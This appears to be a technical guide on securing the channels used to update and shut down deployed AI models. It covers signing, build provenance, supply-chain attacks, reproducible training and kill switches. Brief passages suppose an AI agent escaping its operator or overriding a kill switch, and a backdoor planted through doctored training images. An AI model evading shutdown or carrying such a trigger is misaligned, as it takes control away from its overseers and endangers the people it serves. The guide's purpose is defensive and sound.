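# Securing the update and shutdown channels of deployed AI systems

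## List the messages that can change or stop a deployed model

An AI model is deployed when people or other programs send it requests and act on its answers. The companies that run deployed models often change them by installing newer versions, rewriting the standing instructions or repairing the surrounding software, and they occasionally switch a model off. They do nearly all of this remotely, by sending messages to the machines that run the model. The update channel is the whole path those messages take, from the engineers' source files to the machine that applies an update or carries out a command. A fleet is all the running copies of a model, or all the machines carrying it, that one operator can reach.

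Most of what engineers know about securing update channels comes from ordinary software, which has had them for decades. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) is a reference design for small connected devices, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It describes an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", meaning permission to run new instructions on a distant machine. Whoever controls the channel has that permission for every machine in the fleet, and a faulty message from honest staff reaches as many machines as a hostile one. Securing a channel therefore begins with listing the messages that can pass through it and the people who can send them.

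### Three kinds of fleet

A hosted model runs in data centres, and its users reach it over the internet. The operator owns or rents every machine that holds a copy, so a message can reach the whole fleet quickly and users have no say in whether it takes effect. Even crude methods can stop such a model. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. Vermeer thinks that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Where the developer rents its machines, the cloud company's staff are the ones with physical access to the hardware. For large training runs, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests keeping the work in specific data centres and setting up a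 direct line to the cloud operator, who can shut the hardware down on request. The same measures would work for deployed models.

Other copies run on phones, vehicles and robots, which the operator can update or stop only while they are switched on and connected. In the design by Moran and colleagues, a device either checks a server for updates at intervals or receives a notification from the server. Notification is faster, but it works only if the server can reach the device. Stopping a model on a device can also have physical consequences, beyond the error message that users of a hosted model would see. If the model is steering a moving vehicle, another system has to bring the vehicle to rest.

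Some developers release models with open weights, which means anyone can download the learned numbers that make the model what it is. The developer then has no channel to the downloaded copies. It can post a corrected version, but downloaders don't have to install it, and their copies need not accept a stop command. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that preventing people from running a released model could become "effectively impossible" if the model fits on an unmonitored cluster of computers, and that even a catastrophically dangerous model very likely would fit. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few recipients, the authorities might still contain them, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. Safeguards inside the model offer little help, because anyone who has the weights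 can train them further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that such fine-tuning removes the controls built into the model, though controls on a hosting platform can persist.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues, however, that running open weights at scale still takes specialised computing hardware that most people cannot afford, typically in centralised clusters, so governments still have a point at which to intervene. The two arguments are compatible. Nobody can count on stopping the last copy of an open-weight model, but the owner of a data centre, though not the developer, can probably stop a large service built on one.

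A developer cannot reach a copy of its model on a machine it does not control. Developers most often lose that control by publishing the weights, but they can also lose it by licensing them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that licenses closed weights from a leading developer, fine-tunes them and runs the resulting model on leased data-centre capacity. The weights never become public, but the developer can only invoke its licence terms and cannot shut the model down itself.

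### The messages

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for AI safety, distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, which is the model plus other components such as user interfaces and content filters. An operator can change what users experience by changing the model or the other components.

New weights change the model itself. The files are slow to move and load, and a company has good reason to give their arrival special attention. A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before each user's conversation, may be only one line of text. A configuration change may be just as short, and it can determine which filters are on, which tools the model may use, or which version answers which customer. Either change can have as large an effect as new weights, so file size is a poor guide to how much care a message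 needs. Software patches alter the program that loads the weights and passes requests to them, or the underlying operating system. Moran and colleagues intend their design to carry configuration data and keys as well as software, so one channel may deliver very different kinds of messages.

Revocations withdraw a permission. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes cutting off an AI agent (a model that takes actions through other software) by revoking its security tokens and API keys, the credentials a program uses to identify itself to a service. The model may keep running, but it can no longer reach the network or the applications it was using. TechTarget places this mechanism on a separate control plane, outside the model's reasoning, so that the agent cannot override it. Revoking a certificate, a digital document that confirms the identity of a machine or publisher,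 can cut off a whole fleet in the same way, so it belongs in the inventory even if nobody in the company thinks of it as a way to stop anything.

A stop command halts a model, cuts off access to it or suspends one of its functions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive that arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026 and required the company to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers. Its other models stayed available. The stop was reversible, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that access would begin returning on 1 July. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the company restored access gradually and added a new classifier, a program in the system around the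 model that screens for attempts to exploit it.

### One update, from source to confirmation

Suppose a company's warehouse robots misread a new kind of floor marking, and the company decides to replace the weights. The source here is the training code, data and settings. The build turns the source into a file the robots can load, which for weights means a further training run and often compression. A careful company also keeps provenance, a signed record of which system built the file and from what inputs.

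The next step is signing, which uses a hash and a pair of keys. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method gives 256 bits whether the file holds a sentence or a terabyte. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The company combines the hash with its signing key, a secret number, to produce a signature. A receiver can use the matching public key, which the company can hand to anyone, to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, but not to produce new signatures. A certificate is a signed statement, from a party the receiver already trusts, that ties a public key to a named owner, and it usually has an expiry date. A valid signature is evidence of where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the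 weights are good. A thief who has copied the signing key can also produce valid signatures.

Someone other than the person who made an update should approve it. In the design by Moran and colleagues, the update's author may not upload it to the distribution server or start the update. The author passes it to the fleet operator, who decides whether to approve it. The server then distributes the file with a manifest, a small signed description of the update and the devices it suits. Signatures protect both the file and the manifest, so the robots can detect tampering by the servers and networks in between.

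Before installing a package, each robot's software checks that the signature matches a trust anchor, one of the public keys that the manufacturer placed on the robot beforehand. It checks that the signer has permission for this particular action, that the file is intact, and that it suits this type of robot. The software also compares version numbers, because an attacker who cannot forge a signature may still try to pass off an old, validly signed version with known faults. Engineers call this a rollback attack, as distinct from a rollback, which is the operator's deliberate return to an earlier version.

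If the update passes every check, the robot stores the new weights, halts the old model and starts the new one. A power cut during this process must not leave the robot unusable, and one safeguard is to keep the previous version in storage. Finally, the robot reports back so that the operator knows which machines have the update. This confirmation is easy to neglect, and it matters most for a stop command, because without it the operator doesn't know whether the robot has stopped.

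### Three ways of failing and two errors

An outsider can compromise the channel, for example by stealing a signing key or breaking into the build system. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* says that stealing a model's weights can lead to replicas of the model, and that altering them can lead to worse performance or targeted attacks. Someone with legitimate access can also misuse it, out of malice, for money or under pressure. And people make mistakes, such as choosing a wrong setting or stopping the whole fleet when they meant to stop one machine. A control that addresses one of these threats may do nothing about the others. Signature checks stop an outsider who lacks the key, but they don't stop an employee who misuses access or makes a mistake, because that employee's messages carry valid signatures.

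Stop commands add a further difficulty, since they can go wrong in two opposite directions. A false stop is a shutdown that should not have happened, whether through forgery, misuse or accident. A failed stop is a legitimate command that does not arrive or that the machine does not obey. Measures against one tend to encourage the other. Imagine an engineer whom an alarm reaches in time on 95% of occasions, and whose access carries a 1% chance per year of producing a false stop. If the company requires two such people to agree, and their failures are independent, the yearly chance of a false stop drops to 0.01%, but the chance that a needed stop fails rises from 5% to 9.75%. If instead either person may act alone, failed stops fall to 0.25% and false stops rise to about 2%. (Independence is a generous assumption, as one network outage could silence both people.)

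Designers of American nuclear weapons have long worked under a similar requirement. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, which introduces a documentary on the subject, says that "never" must hold despite accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malicious intent. The Department of Defense limits the probability of a premature detonation in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million.

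The Department of Defense also insists that safety and reliability are different properties. Reliability concerns what must work, while safety concerns how things fail, and engineers pursue safety largely by passive means. For example, a weaklink is a part that a weapon needs in order to detonate, designed to break early in a fire or crash so that the damaged weapon can't go off. The distinction also applies to AI fleets, where an operator should measure false stops and failed stops separately, because a low rate of one doesn't imply a low rate of the other. But a weapon designer can make doing nothing the default in doubtful cases, since an inert warhead is the safe outcome in every accident. No default is always safe for a model, because halting one that a hospital depends on can do harm, and so can leaving one running while it takes part in an attack. The operator therefore has to choose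 the default for each fleet, and sometimes for each function.

### Stopping a model at other levels

Models can also be halted outside the update channel. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, describes emergency shutdowns at several levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure to networks and software. Kill switches are standard in refineries and chemical plants, and several recent bills would require them for AI. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, who may not be the developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. The table combines CSET's levels with the actors and weak points that Colgan and colleagues identify. The hardware row is based on an idea that Mark Nitzberg, of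 the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall: chips that run only while they receive a regular signal.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Restrict one customer's access | Shut the model down for everyone | Developer, cloud provider | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Cloud provider, transit companies, internet exchanges | One missed path is enough to stay connected |
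| Infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Data-centre operator, electricity utility | The operator is unwilling or unreachable; backup power takes over |
| Hardware (proposed) | Withhold the signal from one chip | Withhold it from all chips | Whoever sends the signal | Existing chips may lack the feature |

Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive action that will end the incident, because broad actions do more collateral damage. To find it, responders need to know where the incident originates, who owns the relevant switch, how to contact them and how to verify the result. An IP filter or an access restriction may be enough against a malicious customer of a hosted model. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, coordinated between their owners. A narrow option is not always available.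 The June directive to Anthropic barred only foreign nationals from the two models, including the company's own foreign employees, but the company concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Cutting grid power is a broad action, but it may not shut a data centre down. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

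### A sample inventory

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses, requires teams to describe a system's rollback plan and its support for turning features off, including how long each takes to reach all endpoints. These make good columns for an inventory. The inventory below is for a hypothetical hosted model with 12,000 running copies, spread evenly across three rented data centres.

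| Message | Who can send it | Copies it reaches | How fast | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Release team, after approval | All 12,000, in steps | Two days | Yes, while the old weights remain in storage |
| System-prompt change | Any of 40 product engineers | All 12,000 | Five minutes | Yes, but not the answers already given |
| Patch to the serving software | Infrastructure team | All 12,000, in steps | Six hours | Yes, by reinstalling the previous build |
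| Revocation of one customer's key | Support staff, automated abuse filter | None; one customer loses access | Seconds | Yes, with a new key |
| Revocation of the servers' shared certificate | Two certificate administrators | All 12,000 | Up to an hour | Slowly; every server needs a new certificate |
| Stop command for the model | On-call lead | All 12,000 | Two minutes | Yes, though reloading the weights takes three hours |
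| Power-off of one data centre | Cloud operator, at the developer's request | 4,000 | Ten minutes after the call | Slowly, with possible hardware damage |
| Deletion of the stored weights | Storage administrators | No running copy; prevents restarts | Minutes | Only from a backup |

At this company, new weights need approval and a two-day wait, but any of forty people can change the behaviour of every copy in five minutes by editing the system prompt. Two certificate administrators can also halt the whole service without using the stop command, and if they do this by mistake, recovery could take longer than after a deliberate stop.

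## Prove where an update was built and from what

At the company in the sample inventory, someone has to approve new weights before they go out. That person cannot judge the file by looking at it, because weights are billions of numbers. Compiled software is hardly more readable. In practice, people approve what went into a file (the code, the training data, the test results) and trust that the file came from those inputs. A signature does not establish this, because if someone alters the file before the company signs it, the signature will still be valid. A provenance record is meant to link the file to its inputs.

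### What the record contains

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines developed by software industry consensus, provides a common vocabulary for provenance. The supply chain here is everything that turns source code into the file a customer installs, including components from other suppliers. In SLSA's model, a developer asks a build platform, usually a hosted service, to run a build. The platform's control plane, which its operators manage and developers can't control, fetches the inputs, sets up a separate environment and starts the developer's build steps there. After the build, the control plane writes the provenance. The table shows the main fields of SLSA's format, filled in for the warehouse robots' new weights.

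| Field | What it holds | Entry for the robots' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of each finished file | Hash of the weights file |
| Build type | The template that the build followed | Fine-tune, then compress |
| External parameters | Everything the person requesting the build could set | Address of the training code, choice of settings file |
| Internal parameters (optional) | Settings that the platform chose | Type of chip |
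| Resolved dependencies | Files that the build fetched, with their hashes | Base model, floor-marking images, training library |
| Builder | Identity of the platform, including the people and hardware behind it | The company's training cluster |
| Run details | Run number, start and finish times | Run 311, 2 March, 09:14 to 17:40 |

Some of these entries are more dependable than others. SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted because an attacker may have set them, so the record has to include them and the receiver has to check them. Internal parameters need no check, since anyone who accepts the record already trusts the platform. The list of dependencies has the weakest guarantee, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level. That may be tolerable for ordinary software, but a model's dependencies include its base weights and training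 data, which are the entries that matter most.

At the higher levels, the platform signs the record instead of the developer. A developer can sign a file that came from anywhere, including an infected laptop. The platform's signature ties the file to a particular build and its inputs, provided nobody has tampered with the platform.

None of this has any effect unless somebody checks the record. Under SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, the receiver lists the platforms it recognises, with each platform's public key and the highest level the receiver will credit it with. When a file arrives, the receiver checks the record's signature against those keys, hashes the file and compares the result with the record's subject, and looks up the builder in the list. Then it compares the build type, source repository and external parameters with the values it expects for this product. The robots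 should refuse new weights if a genuine record shows that the training code was an engineer's private copy. They should also refuse a record with a parameter they don't recognise.

The producer can publish the expected values, or the receiver can accept the first release as it stands and raise an alarm when a later record differs from it. Anyone who can edit the expected values can get almost any update accepted, and SLSA suggests that such edits might need two people. A small robot might leave the check to the distribution server, but an attacker who has taken over that server can skip it. A check on the robot itself protects against this.

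### Levels for builds, source and whole chains

SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero.

| Build level | What it requires | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A consistent build process and an automatic record, possibly incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Alteration after the build |
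| 3 | A hardened platform, on which builds cannot influence one another and build steps cannot reach the signing secret | Tampering during the build |

Forging a record is trivial at level 1. At level 2 it takes a deliberate attack, and although the attack may be easy, having to mount one is enough to deter an employee who fears being fired. At level 3 an attacker has to exploit a weakness that, according to SLSA, is beyond most adversaries' abilities. Level 3 still assumes that the platform's operators are honest.

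The levels also apply to one build at a time, so a level 3 file may contain components with no provenance. SLSA allows this because, if a product could rate no higher than its components, every company would have to wait for all its suppliers to reach a level before claiming it. But a company can therefore download a base model of unknown origin, fine-tune it on a hardened platform and truthfully claim level 3 for the result.

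Build levels also do not establish who wrote the source. Version 1.2 of the specification, which SLSA (2025) announced in November, added a Source Track to address this. SLSA's *Source* requirements define level 1 as keeping the source in a version control system, which stores every revision. At level 2 the history is continuous and permanent, and the system issues a tamper-resistant record of who made each change, when, and under which controls. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own technical rules, such as running tests before accepting a change.

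At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, the line of development that releases come from. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is an outsider. Their approval covers only the final version, so edits made during the review must also be reviewed, and moving approved code to another repository generally requires a new approval. Organisations may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates components automatically, but they should do so carefully now that AI models write so much code.

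A single build record usually describes only some of the people and programs that handle an update. in-toto, an open framework whose record format SLSA recommends, covers the whole sequence of steps. in-toto's *Getting started* guide explains that the project's owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps, the people or programs allowed to perform each one, the files that may go in and come out, and an expiry date. Whoever performs a step signs a "link" containing the command and the hashes of the files before and after. The final verifier checks the layout's signature and expiry date, then checks that an authorised party signed each link and that the files match from one step to the next.

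Suppose the robot company's training team produces a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with hash A. The layout can require that the evaluation team and the compression team both start from A. If someone swaps in a different checkpoint after the evaluation, the compression step's link will show a different hash and verification will fail. But the protection depends heavily on how carefully the owner writes the layout, because in-toto's rules allow any file they don't explicitly forbid, and files that nobody declared don't appear in the links.

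### Three attacks and the controls that failed

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had altered Orion's build system to insert malicious code during the build. SolarWinds then signed the product with its real certificate and shipped it through its normal update channel. That December, the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission it believed fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the affected versions. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1% of the customers within reach.

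Reviewing the source would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious code was not in the repository. Customers who checked the update's signature found it valid. The attackers had compromised the build platform. SLSA uses SolarWinds as its example of an attack on the build process, and argues that its higher levels would have made such an attack more difficult. That seems right, but intruders who control the platform itself, not just one build on it, can make it sign a false record, and level 3 does not defend against that.

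Independent rebuilding is a better answer to this threat. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a file that is identical bit for bit. A second party, called a rebuilder, can then build the same source on separate machines and compare hashes. If the original platform had inserted anything, the hashes would differ. SLSA points out that the rebuilders must be independent, since one flaw in software they all use could let an attacker compromise all of them. It adds that a company with secret source code must either show it to outsiders or pay for several build systems of its own. Rebuilding also doesn't detect bad source code, because every rebuilder will reproduce it.

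In xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, the problem was the source code, or at least one of its authors. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a trusted maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then the versions had reached several test editions of Linux, but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

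The xz project had given its attacker, Jia Tan, the authority to publish releases, so no outsider had to steal a key or break in. Build provenance might still have helped a little, because part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public repository, and a record from a hosted build platform could have exposed the difference. But a maintainer who expected that check could have put everything in the repository, where some of the material was already disguised as test data. The project also lacked a second person with the power to refuse a change. Two-party review would have made the attack harder, but not impossible. The reviewer would have had to see through the disguise, and SLSA accepts pseudonymous contributors, so a patient attacker might control both of the accounts that approve a change. Investigators suspect that several accounts that pressed the original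 xz maintainer to share control belonged to the same operation.

Valid provenance did not protect users from an attack on 11 May 2026 on TanStack, a family of open-source components for building websites. The components are distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's release process and used that process's identity to publish malicious packages. *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attack's entry in the public security-flaw database OSV, lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each, all published within about six minutes. Their provenance was valid and pointed to the right repository and release process. The malicious code spread by itself to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral, and OpenAI replaced certificates afterwards.

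Downstream victims then had to find out whether the attackers had got into their own products. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the production code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

Several reports said the TanStack packages had valid level 3 provenance. SLSA's maintainers replied that the records were genuine but that the platform behind them met only level 2. The platform was a hosted service that signed its records, which helps against an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't produce a record from the real repository. Level 2 does not require isolation between builds. At level 3, one build must not be able to plant files that another will use, access the platform's secrets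 or leave anything behind that affects a later build, and the attack broke all three rules. The maintainers concluded that a platform meeting level 3 would have blocked the attack.

They have an obvious interest in defending their scheme, but the published definitions support them, since level 3 differs from level 2 by requiring isolated builds and a signing secret that the builds cannot reach. However, nobody can tell from a record whether the platform that signed it isolates its builds, so a receiver has to know this beforehand and set the platform's level in its own list accordingly. Checking that the packages came from the expected builder would not have helped either, because they did come from it.

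The maintainers also concede that although an isolated level 3 platform faithfully turns source into a package, its records cannot rule out malicious source or build instructions. Isolation can also move the trust elsewhere. On GitHub, the hosting service that TanStack used, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared build procedure that they did not write, so they have to trust whoever controls it. The maintainers therefore recommend other controls alongside provenance, including source-level records, independent rebuilders and monitoring. Both of the runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failed", and an alert for failed runs that still published packages could have come within minutes. Because the attack took six minutes, the alert might not have prevented publication, but it could have shortened the time the packages stayed available by hours.

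### Training as a build

A training run fits SLSA's description of a build, with code, settings and data going in and a file of weights coming out. An outsider can often rebuild a program on an ordinary computer, but rebuilding a large model would require the complete training data and about as much computing power as the developer used. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a survey that identifies the cost of retraining as a particular obstacle for large language models.

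Even someone who could afford to repeat the training run would probably not get the same file. Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, such as the order in which the model sees its data. Engineers can remove it by fixing the starting value, or seed, of each random-number generator. Variation from rounding is harder to remove. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With four significant digits, adding 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1000, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1001. Most training runs use graphics processors (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of additions in parallel, in an order that can vary with the type of chip and the scheduling of the work. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing these effects, explains that the small discrepancies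 can accumulate over a training run into different weights and different behaviour. A mismatch therefore does not prove that anyone cheated. An auditor could accept weights that are close to the original, but would have to set a limit on the difference, and a deliberate change might fall within that limit.

Experts disagree somewhat about how serious this problem is. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, considers the irreproducibility of machine learning largely a myth that careful engineering can dispel. One research team has reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. According to more cautious guidance from PyTorch, the widely used training software, training can be repeatable on a given platform and software release, but developers generally cannot count on identical results across different chips or versions.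 This is a serious restriction for a rebuilder, because machines with the same chip and software version as the original are also more likely to share its faults.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) shows that training can be reproduced exactly across different hardware, at least for a small language model. Its developers made every operation reproducible to the last bit, from the initial weights to the final checkpoint, on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA and Apple graphics chips. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps of training, with a tool that lets anyone re-run any step on consumer hardware. The matrix multiplications that make up most of the work ran several times slower than in a standard setup. The library that makes the operations reproducible is proprietary, which somewhat undermines the project's aim of removing the need for trust.

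Frequent checkpoints allow auditors to check a run in pieces. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides it into 1,000 stretches. An auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the next 100 steps and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. If somebody interfered in a single stretch, an auditor who repeats 50 stretches at random has only a 5% chance of finding the interference. Repeating every stretch takes as much computation as the original training, though many auditors could share the work. A company that keeps its data secret cannot invite the public to do this. Reproducible training also costs several times as much as normal training, so such a company has little commercial reason to make its largest runs reproducible.

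Rebuilding remains practical for smaller parts of the pipeline. Fine-tuning the robots' model on a few thousand images might take a day, so the company could do it twice on matching machines under separate administrators. Compressing and packaging the finished weights takes even less computation, and engineers can often make those steps exactly repeatable. A second build from the final checkpoint would then show whether someone altered the weights between the last evaluation and the release, with no need to repeat the training.

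### What researchers have built and measured

For the rest of the run, a company has to rely on records made at the time. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what these records should cover: the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, settings including random seeds, the type of chip, and the logs and output files. The records are signed and include the hash of the exact weights they describe, so nobody can attach them to another model. A gate then admits the model to the company's systems, quarantines it or blocks it. Models with too little evidence are quarantined. This position paper includes a plan for testing but no measurements.

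*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a working prototype from Intel researchers, runs each stage of training inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software is running there. At the end of each stage, the system signs a record of the inputs and outputs. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links every model back to its data. The records go into a transparency log, which anyone with access can add to but nobody can change without being detected. In preliminary tests on two small language models, the system slowed training by less than 8%.

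The 8% figure is encouraging, but it came from fine-tuning and isn't an estimate for a run on tens of thousands of chips. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that hardware support for such statements is still incomplete for GPUs, which do most of the computing in large training runs. They also had to assume that the log's operators are honest.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes another prototype, which issues in-toto records for each training run. It allows only training procedures its designers have approved, because users who could run any code they liked could also falsify the record. So far the procedures cover only classification and regression tasks, in which a model sorts inputs into categories or predicts a number. The restriction makes sense for security, but a research laboratory would find it hard to accept because its engineers change the training code all the time.

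A record of the datasets available to a training run does not show which data the run used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes adding zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm mathematically that a computation followed stated rules without seeing the private data. The provenance record then shows which datasets were eligible, and the proof shows which batches and updates went into the weights.

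The largest measurement so far concerns whether engineers list everything their pipelines depend on. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a machine-learning pipeline into stages and, to save time, repeats a stage only when one of its declared inputs has changed. They replayed 38,083 changes from the projects' histories and looked for cases where DVC would reuse an old result although the code or configuration behind it had changed. This happened in 3.3% of the changes and affected 31% of the projects. They examined 40 of the cases by hand and found that 36 involved a real undeclared dependency.

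Stages that evaluate a model were the most exposed, which should worry anyone who approves updates, because they might see a correctly signed test result for new weights that came from an older version of the test. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that checks who signed each piece of evidence, how old it is and which files it describes, and tried nine kinds of manipulation or fault on it. It stopped eight, while a gate that only verified signatures stopped three. The undeclared dependency got past every gate they tested, so better gates would not solve this problem.

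Software that finds the code files each stage loads and adds them to the declared list automatically seems to remedy this with little extra work. In the replay, it reduced the share of changes with an outdated result from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the pipelines still avoided 81.6% of the work, compared with 83.4% before. However, the improvement partly reflects how it was measured, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used the same kind of automatic search to decide which results were outdated. Both the 3.3% and the 0.4% leave out files that the search cannot find, such as those a program selects while it is running. Public repositories may also be less carefully kept than a company's release pipeline.

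Random repetition can catch some of what the automatic search misses. If a company repeats a random fraction *ρ* of the results it would otherwise reuse, an undeclared dependency that affects *n* releases escapes every check with probability (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. With *ρ* at 5%, the dependency has about a 36% chance of going unnoticed through 20 releases. That chance falls below 5% only after roughly 60 releases, and the company will have shipped most of those updates based on bad evidence.

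### Accurate records of a harmful model

A model with a complete, truthful record may still have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. For example, someone might have added a few doctored images to the robots' training set so that the robots ignore a person wearing a particular badge. The dataset's hash would be correct, the platform would have run the approved code, and every signature would be valid. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors, and that scanning the files will not reliably find them.

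Ordinary software has the same difficulty in principle, as the xz Utils backdoor showed, but a suspicious reader can go through its source code. SLSA's two-party review depends on showing reviewers a readable comparison of the old and new versions, which works well for a line of training code or a system prompt. But two reviewers cannot carefully read a few million new training examples, and a comparison of old and new weights is only a long list of changed numbers. They can review how the company collected the data and test the finished model, but neither lets them read what the model will do.

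Provenance is more useful once somebody has found the problem. If the robot company learns in June that a supplier's images have been doctored since January, it can search its records for every set of weights trained on them, including later models that started from an affected checkpoint. It can withdraw those versions and return the robots to a version that predates the doctored images. Without the records, it would have to test every model it released that year for a trigger it might not know.

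## Sign updates so that one stolen key is not enough

The robot company can use provenance to check where a file came from, but each robot that receives the file relies mostly on a signature. In many update systems, one key makes every signature that the machines accept, so anyone who can use that key can install software on the whole fleet.

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined the update systems of the time, including those of several Linux distributions, Firefox and Google's desktop programs. The systems that signed their files required only one key's signature. Many of the systems' makers also had no secure way to withdraw a stolen key.

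Two Linux publishers, Fedora and Red Hat, had break-ins in the summer of 2008. At Fedora, the intruder reached the server on which staff typed the passphrase for the signing key. Fedora issued a new key but delivered it in a package signed with the old one, and a thief with the old key could have sent out a replacement the same way. Red Hat kept its key in special hardware and believed that nobody could copy it without physical access, but the intruder still got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, signed. An attacker who controls the system that sends files to such hardware can get them signed without copying the key. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key, since the receiving machine would accept the file either way.

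### Four roles instead of one key

Samuel and Mathewson, with Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine, proposed The Update Framework (TUF), an open design that splits the single key's authority among several keys. TUF grew out of Thandy, the updater for the anonymity software Tor. Mathewson (2009) designed Thandy on the assumption that an attacker might control the download servers. TUF has four required roles, each of which has its own keys and signs a small file of metadata (information about the updates). The last column of the table gives expiry periods that the robot company might choose.

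| Role | What its file lists | Where the keys belong | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline | 1 year |
| Targets | The hash and size of every file that robots may install | Offline | 90 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets file | Offline if practical, often online | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online | 1 day |

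An offline key sits on a device with no network connection, so a person has to fetch it to sign anything. A server signs automatically with an online key. Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the probability that someone steals it multiplied by the damage the thief could do. They admit that nobody can measure either one well, but the risk falls if the most powerful keys are used least and stored most carefully. TUF assigns its roles accordingly.

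Each robot leaves the factory with a copy of the root file. When it checks for updates, it first fetches any newer root file and then the tiny timestamp file. If the timestamp file points to a new snapshot, the robot downloads the snapshot, then the new targets file, and finally the weights. At every step it checks that enough of the right keys signed the file, that the file has not expired, and that its version number is no lower than in the robot's previous copy. It installs the weights only if their hash and size match those in the targets file. The targets role signs only this short list of hashes and sizes, which could also cover system prompts and configuration files.

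The targets role can also delegate, authorising another set of keys to sign for some of the files. A supplier of speech software could sign updates to the robots' speech model and nothing else. Samuel and colleagues tried delegation on the Python Package Index, a public collection that then held over 8,000 software libraries, and gave each library its own role. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, roughly what Python's existing tool downloaded on each run. For a fleet that receives a few large models, the overhead would be negligible.

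### Old versions and hidden updates

TUF's version numbers prevent rollback attacks, in which an attacker supplies old but validly signed files. A robot that has accepted version 12 of the targets file will reject version 11, even if version 11 is validly signed.

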